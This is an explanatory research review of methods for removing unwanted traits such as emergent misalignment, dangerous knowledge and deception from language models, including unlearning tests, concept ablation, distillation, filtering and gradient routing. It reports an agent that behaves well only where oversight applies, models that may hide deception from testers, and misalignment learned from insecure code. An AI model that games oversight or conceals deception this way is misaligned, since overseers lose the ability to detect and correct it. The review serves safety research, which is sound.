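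Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this for facts. They randomly split the facts that a method should have removed into two groups, train the edited model on the first group, and test it only on the second. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help the model guess the others. For example, the first group might include the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948, and the second the date of an unrelated treaty. If training on the first group enables the model to give the treaty's date, that date must still have been in its weights.

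Training on the first group of questions alone can help the model answer the second group correctly, because the removal method worked on both groups together. If the method gave the model a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly, training on some of them can reverse it for all.

The test compares the edited model with the original after the same training:

recovery rate = (edited model's accuracy on the second group) / (original model's accuracy on the second group)

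Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, training on 628 multiple-choice questions and testing on 157 others. They tested three unlearning methods, which train a model further to make it forget. The first raises the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text. The second disrupts the model's activations when it processes unwanted material, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when the model kept most of its general performance. Even when they applied the second method so strongly that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the forgotten dates largely came back.

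The results differed for facts learned in later fine-tuning. The researchers taught the model random birthdays for made-up people, removed the birthdays, and ran the same test. The recovery rate was still high for the method that disrupts activations but less than 35% for the other two. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, an experiment that teaches a model a trait and then removes it will overstate how thoroughly the same method would remove a trait learned in pre-training.

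The birthdays also provided a check on the test. After training on the first group, a model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the second, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. Training on some birthdays therefore taught it almost nothing about the rest.

None of the three methods was pruning, so the result is a reason to test pruned models in the same way but does not predict how they will score. Zeroing weights destroys the values they held, which further training with a loss does not necessarily do. The test could still uncover a second copy elsewhere in the network, or a detector that had only its outgoing weights zeroed.

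The test can also miss knowledge that remains in the network. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a separate place, training on some facts might not uncover the rest. They tried a moderately hard version, in which a model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others like them. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays had fallen to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. They add that the test does not work for skills such as coding, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. The same difficulty applies to deception. Learning to deceive in some situations may help a model deceive in others, so engineers could not tell whether its deception in those other situations came from old knowledge or new.

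### When the retraining data reward the trait

The backdoor and place-name experiments had nearly opposite results. Clean photographs gave the face-recognition network no training signal to rebuild its response to the sunglasses, and the response did not return. Retraining on news text rewarded DistilBERT for recognising places, and it had nearly regained that ability after two epochs. This is not a controlled comparison, because the networks, tasks and cuts also differed, but the results agree with the prediction based on the gradients.

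Even text that engineers chose for its lack of offensive language will rarely be perfectly clean. If pruning only disconnected the model's knowledge of insults, a few remaining examples might restore much more knowledge than they contain, as a few hundred facts did for Deeb and Roger. If pruning removed the knowledge, the examples can teach the model only what they contain and what it can infer from them.

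If the wanted task rewards a trait, retraining can bring it back even if pruning removed it completely. For example, an agent that earns more reward by misleading other agents can relearn that behaviour when it is retrained in the same environment. Engineers would have to change the environment or the reward, then check that the wanted skill survives.

Engineers could find out which problem they have by giving the same retraining to a similar network that never had the trait. If that network also develops the trait, it is coming from the retraining data, but if only the pruned network does, the cut probably left something behind. Training such a control from scratch is practical for small models, but for a large one it would take about as much compute as the pre-training that Ngo hoped to save.

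## Retraining methods meant to keep the trait from returning

Engineers can try to stop retraining from rebuilding the unwanted trait by changing the network's activations during retraining, its weights beforehand, or the retraining data. Researchers have tested a method of each kind, but on unpruned networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about Ngo's plan.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

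Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 for models that pick up an unwanted trait while learning a narrow task. Engineers choose one or more directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. Throughout fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations of selected layers, so the model has to learn the task without them. Afterwards, they run the model without removing anything.

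To remove a direction, they project it out. If *h* is the list of activations for one token and *u* is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · u) u

If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). A token with more of the concept, such as (2.6, 1.8), also ends up at (0.8, −0.6), so later layers receive the same vector for both tokens.

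The projection changes the gradient in the same way. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = g − (g · u) u

The gradient with respect to *h* has no component along *u*, so training doesn't directly push the layer that produces *h* to write more of the concept. Nor does it push the weights that read h′ to respond to the concept, because their gradients are proportional to an input that lacks it. Engineers can therefore stop projecting when training ends without exposing much new reliance on the concept. But the old reliance remains, so if the original model already used *u* to deceive people, it could do so again once the projection stops.

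In module pruning, the projection could protect only the retraining step. Engineers would have to find the directions in the original network, zero the module, and then project the directions out while retraining the rest.

The original experiments used emergent misalignment, a side effect that Betley and others reported in 2025. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when they presented the same code as teaching material. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare Casademunt's results with their own for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Writing vulnerable code counts as success in this comparison because it was the task the model had to learn.

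| Training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Vulnerable code on the task |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Not reported | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active components, each with its own direction, called a feature. In both versions, people had to decide which directions represented something unwanted.

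The version with principal components cut misaligned answers by a factor of eight and kept about 83% of what fine-tuning had added on the task. The version with sparse autoencoder features cut them by only 40%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarises the original paper as finding a tenfold reduction on two models, which leaves out the difference between the two versions. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues counted every response, the share of misaligned answers after ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1% instead of 4.0%, so the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the scoring.

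### Removing the concept only at run time

If a few directions carry the unwanted concept, engineers might skip the special training and remove those directions whenever the finished model runs. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared the two approaches on models that had learned to write vulnerable code. The study first tested whether warnings in training data work. A model fine-tuned on vulnerable code labelled "DO NOT USE" wrote such code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% without the labels and 16.7% before fine-tuning.

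Enkhbayar then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active when a model wrote this code, and fixed four of them at zero. When the features were off only at run time, the model still produced vulnerable code 88% of the time. Enkhbayar attributes this to redundant circuits that compensate, which would be a case of self-repair. After fine-tuning with the features off, the rate was 0%, and general programming ability fell modestly.

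This is a small study by one researcher, on code generation and models of at most 3 billion parameters. It fixes features at zero instead of projecting out directions. The features came from one model and the experiment with warnings used another, so the 88% has no clear baseline. Enkhbayar does not report how much programming ability the model lost, what text the model was trained on while the features were off, or any run of the same fine-tuning with the features left on. Ordinary training on secure code might account for much of the reduction.

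Run-time removal sometimes works. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, after which 2.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Projecting out one direction at run time reduced this to 0.3%, compared with 1.3% when they projected it out during training. But the run-time version refused to answer 65 of 800 questions, while the other methods produced at most 12 refusals. It also did much worse at the medical task, scoring 1.18 out of 5, compared with 2.28 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.85 for projection during training. Removing a direction from a finished model takes away everything that depends on it, including abilities the model could have learned another way if it had trained without the direction.

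### The trait can take another route

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to projecting activations at all, because a model may need the concept for legitimate work. Their alternative, GRASP, restricts the weight updates. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix. This pattern consists of a direction *v* that the matrix reads and a direction *u* that it writes. GRASP then discards the first run, starts again from the original weights, and removes the pattern from every gradient *G*:

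G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

On the insecure-code task, the retrained model gave no misaligned answers and wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time. Nobody had to label the concept, but the method assumes that the unwanted trait dominates the weight changes and that the task is varied enough to spread over many weaker patterns. To use it after pruning, engineers would have to let the trait return once, identify the weight changes that brought it back, and retrain again without them.

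When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled examples to find the direction, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two, because the longer training changed the model in ways the restriction didn't block.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied this kind of return more closely. They selected 20 sparse autoencoder features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. To qualify, a feature had to cause misalignment when they pushed it one way in the original model, and reduce misalignment when they pushed it the other way in a misaligned model. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, with an added penalty whenever a selected feature moved in the harmful direction:

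loss = (ordinary loss) + λ × average of Σ (harmful change in each feature)²

With no penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ set to 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ set to 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalising random features did not help.

These results came from one pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so the earlier layers must have been able to produce it another way. When they searched again, they found different features in the same layer that could also cause misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. Anyone who projects out a fixed list of directions during retraining would probably have the same problem and need to repeat the search as training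 continues.

A direction that works in one model can do harm in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from one fine-tuned on medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. But features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found using financial advice reduced misalignment by an average of 93% when they fine-tuned the model in six other areas with a moderate penalty. The two studies used different models and methods, which may explain the different results, but engineers can't assume that a published direction for "misalignment" fits their model.

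A simpler precaution is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of seven training runs that showed the effect, they found an earlier checkpoint at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment. For a pruned network, stopping early would help only if useful skills return before the trait does. They did not in DistilBERT, which relearned to label place names within two epochs.

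### Distillation after unlearning

All these methods start from weights that may still hold the trait. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how much that starting point matters. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. In a separate experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. For comparison, they trained models without the unwanted material.

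They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to copy the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The loss on each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

Lee and colleagues trained two students to imitate a teacher, the model that had never learned the unwanted ability. One student started from the full model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to behave almost identically to the teacher, but when they were fine-tuned on the unwanted material, the first relearned the ability quickly, while the second took about as long as the teacher.

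In practice, a developer who wants to remove an ability doesn't have a teacher that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore made one by suppressing the ability in the full model, and developed a procedure called UNDO:

1. Suppress the ability with an existing unlearning method. The one they used most trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all next tokens on the forget set, while predicting the retain set normally.
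2. Copy the suppressed model and damage all the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or has made one pass through the pre-training data.

The damage follows the formula

w_damaged = (1 − α) · w_suppressed + α · β · N

where *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 that draws a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.29. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both numbers to 1 replaces it with a random one.

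Unwanted material left in the training text is less of a danger in the third step than in Ngo's plan, because the student learns to match the teacher's output rather than the text. On a Korean passage, the student learns to reproduce the suppressed teacher's uncertain predictions, even though the correct next word is in the data. Lee and colleagues could therefore use unfiltered text and had to label only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.

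To measure resistance to relearning, they fine-tuned each model on the forget set and calculated

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where *P* is performance on the removed ability afterwards, and "filtered" refers to a model trained from scratch without it. If the suppressed model recovers to 80% accuracy, the filtered model reaches 20% and the UNDO model 35%, robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75.

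More damage made the model more robust but took more training to repair. For Korean, the trade-off between robustness and training was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of the filtered models with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train from scratch. β mattered less, and even shrinking the weights without adding noise could work.

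A saving of 20% to 40% is useful, but the method still needs far more training than Ngo had in mind. Milder damage needs less retraining but makes the trait easier to restore. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO made two unlearning methods more resistant to relearning, but performance on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the damaged model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pre-training did.

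The suppressed model used as the teacher also has to be good at the wanted tasks, because the student copies its faults. On arithmetic, one unlearning method left a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it was meant to unlearn. The best method left a teacher with 80% on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Distillation worked less well from the weaker teacher. The student also copies any trace of an unwanted trait that the teacher still shows. Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 work by Cloud and others that found misalignment can spread from one model to another through distillation.

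Lee and colleagues did not try pruning as a way to suppress the ability, but it could replace the first step of their method. Engineers would zero the module, damage the remaining weights, and train the damaged network to match the pruned one. Because the damage covers the whole network, it could weaken backup copies that the search for the module missed.

### Filtered models as a yardstick

A removed ability should be as hard to teach to a pruned model as to one that never had it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to teach knowledge of dangerous biology to models that never had it. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the subject. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training text. The strictest filter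 removed all flagged documents. A milder one, used in the last stage of training, ran them through a small classifier and put back those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

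A second test is more relevant to Ngo's retraining step. O'Brien and colleagues took an unfiltered model and suppressed its biology knowledge using circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the weights that scramble the model's activations on harmful text. This method is unrelated to the connection cuts of Li and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of dangerous biology. The suppression quickly stopped working, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about the missing topics from the same articles. Retraining on clean data therefore doesn't keep an ability from returning if the earlier step only suppressed it.

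O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could test whether pruning works better than filtering. They could prune the biology knowledge from an unfiltered model, retrain it on clean text, and compare it with a filtered model over the same 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not much training, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. The biology dataset and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model that never learned the information could still use it after looking it up.

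Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text from pre-training data in 2025 and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect the difference arises because knowing a fact requires precise information from a small set of documents, while a model can be toxic or comply with harmful requests without such information.

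This is a problem for Ngo's own example of offensive language. If a model trained on little toxic text can still learn to be toxic after a little fine-tuning, a pruned model may do the same no matter how thorough the pruning was. Fast relearning would then be weak evidence about whether the pruning had worked, and engineers would have to rely on controlling what the model encounters later.

### Costs and prior knowledge

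The table compares the methods as researchers tested them.

| Method | Cost | What engineers need | Largest model | What they tried to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | One round of fine-tuning, plus finding directions in each model | Labelled directions for the unwanted concept | 32 billion parameters | Misaligned answers after training on a narrow task |
| UNDO | 60–80% of training from scratch at its strongest; less with milder damage | Examples of the wanted and unwanted abilities | About 2 billion | Korean, arithmetic, and knowledge relevant to weapons |
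| Filtering before pre-training | Full pre-training, plus less than 1% | A way to recognise the material in any document | 6.9 billion | Knowledge of dangerous biology |

Concept ablation takes the least compute to run but requires the most knowledge of the model's internals. Engineers would not need to search for the trait's directions if training had confined it to a known place, as gradient routing tries to do by limiting which weights certain data can update. UNDO doesn't require them to know where the ability is, but they have to be able to tell when the teacher no longer has it. A test of text prediction is enough for Korean, but a teacher that had only learned to hide deception from its testers could pass a similar test for deception.

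Filtering requires no access to the model, but it works only if the trait comes from recognisable documents. A list of virology terms catches most papers on virology, but there is no comparable list for agency because people pursue goals in almost every novel, news report and business email.

None of these experiments tested whether the method keeps out goal-directed agency or deception specifically. Emergent misalignment comes closest, since some of the unwanted answers involve manipulation or a wish for power. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, misalignment rose most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points, but they did not apply concept ablation to that model. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, suggests but does not test that concept ablation might stop deception from developing during training. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) does test deception,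 but it fine-tunes the model only on deceptive examples after each cut, so it measures whether a network can relearn the trait when trained on examples of it.

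## Training a trait into a removable module on purpose

A trait in a finished network may have no module, or it may have several. Engineers can avoid searching for them by deciding before training where the trait will form. Ngo hinted at this with his idea of training agents to misbehave in limited ways. Since 2024, researchers have developed several methods based on a more controlled version of the idea, in which they reserve part of a network for the unwanted trait, use labelled examples to direct the learning there, and delete that part after training.

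### Gradient routing

After running a network forwards, a training program works backwards from the loss to find the gradients. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward run alone and changed the backward one. They multiply the gradient on chosen connections by a number α, which depends on the training example:

routed gradient at v = Σ α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

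The sum covers every later part *u* that takes the output of *v* as input. Training is ordinary if α is 1 everywhere, but no learning signal passes back through a connection where α is 0. Every part of the network still contributes to every prediction, but an example changes only the parts that its learning signal reaches.

Suppose two neurons each have an incoming weight with a gradient of −0.3, and the step size is 0.1. Training on an ordinary sentence raises both weights by 0.03. For a sentence about viruses, the engineers set α to 0 on the second neuron's output, so only the first neuron's weight rises.

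In an early test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the gradients so that digits 0 to 4 shaped the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 shaped the other 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would not have produced this separation, because a code learned from one group of digits normally holds enough information to redraw the other.

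### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues turned gradient routing into a removal procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: add randomly initialised neurons to chosen layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget set, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the added neurons do most of the learning.
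3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune for a few steps on wanted text to repair the damage.

They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model that learned to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. To imitate imperfect labelling, they left some of these stories unlabelled and treated them as wanted text.

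When some labels were missing, the routed model forgot more than a model trained on filtered data, both immediately after ablation and after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. However, the routed model was worse at other stories, and its quality fell further as more data was routed. When every label was present, routing lost this advantage, and the filtered model resisted relearning best. After a correction for its general weakness, the routed model resisted about as well as one treated with representation misdirection (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its activations on unwanted text.

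A larger experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closer to Ngo's full procedure because it includes deletion, retraining and a test for relearning. They trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those neurons, fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text, and then tested relearning by training it for 20 steps on two examples from a biology forget set. The table gives the loss at each stage, with the lowest biology loss reached during relearning.

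| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Ablation alone raised the loss on ordinary text more than the loss on biology. After the repair, the biology loss was 0.182 above its starting point, which means perplexity was about 20% higher, while perplexity on ordinary text was only about 3% higher. Ordinary retraining restored wanted performance more fully than the removed ability, as Ngo had hoped. But two examples are a weak attempt at relearning, and a 20% rise in perplexity leaves a good deal of biology knowledge in the model.

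### The DIAMOND and GHOST experiment

Cloud and colleagues also routed behaviour in a small reinforcement learning experiment. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with two special squares, DIAMOND and GHOST, in random positions. An episode ended when the agent reached either of them, or after 32 moves. The researchers wanted the agent to go to DIAMOND and not to GHOST, but the training program could identify which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight. At the start of each episode, each special square had a fixed probability of being put under oversight. If the agent finished on a special square without oversight, the program could detect only that it had reached one of the two.

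The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares. An agent trained in the ordinary way received −1 for reaching a GHOST under oversight and +1 for finishing anywhere else. It learned to avoid a GHOST under oversight and to seek a nearby one otherwise.

The routed agent had two small sub-networks, a DIAMOND expert and a GHOST expert, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended on a DIAMOND under oversight, only the DIAMOND expert learned from it, and the gate learned to favour that expert. Episodes that ended on a GHOST under oversight had the equivalent effect on the GHOST expert and the gate. Episodes without oversight updated the whole network. After training, the researchers switched off the GHOST expert and let the DIAMOND expert act alone.

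At 1% oversight, the DIAMOND expert did better than the alternatives, though Cloud and colleagues describe its performance only as "nontrivial". At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. An agent that learned only from episodes with a known outcome failed to learn the task no matter how long it trained.

Deleting the GHOST expert stopped the agent from seeking one destination but left it able to reach the other. This worked partly because each expert received the whole grid as input and could learn to navigate by itself. Cloud and colleagues warn that an agent will not generally behave coherently after losing a part, and that the environment was simple and narrow.

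### Why unlabelled examples end up in the module

With 1% of outcomes labelled, nearly all the learning came from episodes that updated the whole network, yet the unwanted behaviour did not spread throughout it. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples create features in the module that are useful for the wider trait. Those features are also active on unlabelled examples and help to predict them, which reduces the error and so the pressure to learn the same features elsewhere.

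A toy calculation shows part of the effect. Suppose the prediction on an example of the trait is *r* + *f*, where *r* comes from the part of the network that engineers will keep and *f* from the module. Both start at 0 and the correct total is 1. A labelled example changes only *f*, and an unlabelled one changes both by the same amount. If a fraction *p* of the examples have labels, training ends with

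r = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

With half the examples labelled, *r* is 1/3, so deleting the module removes two thirds of the trait. If a filter removes the labelled half from the training data instead, *r* reaches 1, because there is no module to share in learning the trait from the other half. With 1% labelled, *r* is almost 1/2, so an equal split of the learning can't explain a clean separation.

Absorption requires the module to receive more than an equal share of each update. This is plausible because a neuron that already responds strongly to the trait gets larger gradients on its outgoing weights than a neuron that barely responds, so it learns faster. One attention head outgrew the others in a similar way in the proof by Nguyen, Bair and Kolter.

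This happens only if the module is switched on. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each topic an expert that runs only on text labelled with that topic. In the forest-story test, the unlabelled stories went to the expert for ordinary text, which learned about forests from them. Removing the forest expert helped only when every label was present.

Absorption can also capture more than engineers want. When Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single number in a model's activations, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Sacramento", but also "Oregon" and "Texas". Removing California this way might also damage the model's knowledge of other states.

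### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, calculate all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero just before the update. Cloud's team had previously masked the gradients of activations. Masking a neuron's output in this way did not stop unwanted text from changing the neuron's outgoing weights, and it also altered the gradients of everything earlier in the network.

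Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer and treats each of three kinds of training data differently.

| Training data | Forward run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | All weights |
| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |

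The wanted examples prepare the network for ablation, because it practises working without the reserved weights throughout training.

The researchers tested how well this copes with labelling errors by training a model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. The model had 64 million parameters, and each layer reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. To measure how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network, they trained ordinary models on English plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the ablated model:

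leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second count to the first, about 0.007. By this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models across the range tested (8 to 64 million parameters).

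Routing made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished training about as good at English as a filtered model was 80% of the way through its training. But at any given level of English performance, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off all the masks, and measured how large an update text in each language produced in each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, and by much more than English text did. But the two languages produced updates of almost equal size in the remaining weights, which is surprising if so little Spanish leaks into them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

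Their second test used real labelling errors. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's topic labels. Articles labelled as medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology, so filtering out only the biology articles misses some of it. Filtering out the related subjects as well catches more, but it also keeps the model from learning those subjects. At any given level of performance on other topics, the SGTM model performed worse on biology than either filtered model, but it needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

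Shilov and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
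| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as long to undo as RMU, and about as long as filtering. Some of this resistance may arise because the SGTM model is slightly worse in general. An earlier checkpoint of the model filtered for biology alone, chosen to match the SGTM model on other topics, relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

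A developer may want to keep a dangerous ability for some users, such as vaccine researchers, and withhold it from everyone else. Filtering would require a separate model for each group. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to supply all the versions from one training run. Each layer has a large core block of neurons and a small auxiliary module for each restricted topic, and their outputs add up:

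h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here *Eᵢ* is the core or one of the modules, and *mᵢ* is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The label on the training data, rather than a learned router, determines which modules are on.

In the main experiment, the core text consisted of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, 16 billion tokens in all. The four restricted topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. The model had 800 million parameters, and each module was a tenth as wide as the core block. A batch of core text went through these steps:

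1. The program switches on the core. With probability 0.2, it also switches on one module at random.
2. The model predicts the text, and the program computes the loss from the combined output.
3. The program updates every part that was on. The core therefore learns to work with or without a module.

A batch of virology text went differently:

1. The program switches on the core and the virology module, and leaves the other modules off.
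2. The model predicts the text from their combined output.
3. The program always updates the virology module. With probability 0.5, it also updates the core, which here includes the attention heads and everything else the topics share.

Updating the core more often on restricted text makes the model better at the topic but leaves more of the ability behind when someone removes the module.

Roland and colleagues score each version of the model by a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each topic falls during training. Then

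compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach this version's loss) / (steps it needs to reach its own final loss)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If the version without the virology module predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did at step 4,000, its ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the version has lost nothing, so for a removed topic, lower is better. The ratio rarely gets near 0, because general knowledge of language also helps with specialist text. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, even a model trained without stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them. GRAM scored 0.61 with that module off, and 0.99 on stories about aliens with that module on.

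In the 800-million-parameter experiment, GRAM came close to the filtered models on core text, the topics left on and the topics removed. Filtering needed five times as much training to produce the five versions. The researchers also fine-tuned each version on about half a million tokens of the removed topic to see how well it could then perform on that topic. The fine-tuning largely reversed the effect of an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards equal probabilities on unwanted text, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

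A simpler approach did equally well on these tests. It trains a core model without the restricted text, freezes it, and then trains a small LoRA addition for each topic. Engineers with perfect labels might therefore not need gradient routing. However, GRAM's modules worked well together, while the LoRA additions interfered with one another, and GRAM performed far better when labels were missing.

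Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels to test the effect of missing ones. For GRAM, they switched on and updated everything whenever a batch had no label. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as core text. The ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but have not confirmed this. A ratio of 0.60 is far from complete removal, since it matches what an ordinary model knows after 60% of its training.

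Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with fully labelled data at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology and removing the other three topics. As the models grew, the ratios on removed topics fell for GRAM, LoRA and filtering, while core performance stayed close to that of the ordinary models. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language patterns, which transfer to any topic, whereas larger ones learn more that is specific to a topic. The ratios after fine-tuning also fell with size, but this trend makes the larger models look better than they are, because they gave every size the same half a million tokens for relearning. At 2 billion parameters and above, they trained each model only once.

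### Preventative steering and inoculation

Engineers can also supply an unwanted trait during training without storing it in the network's own weights. Chen, Arditi and others introduced preventative steering in 2025, using what they call persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. During fine-tuning, the engineers add the vector *v*, scaled by a coefficient *c*, to the activations in one layer:

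h′ = h + c · v

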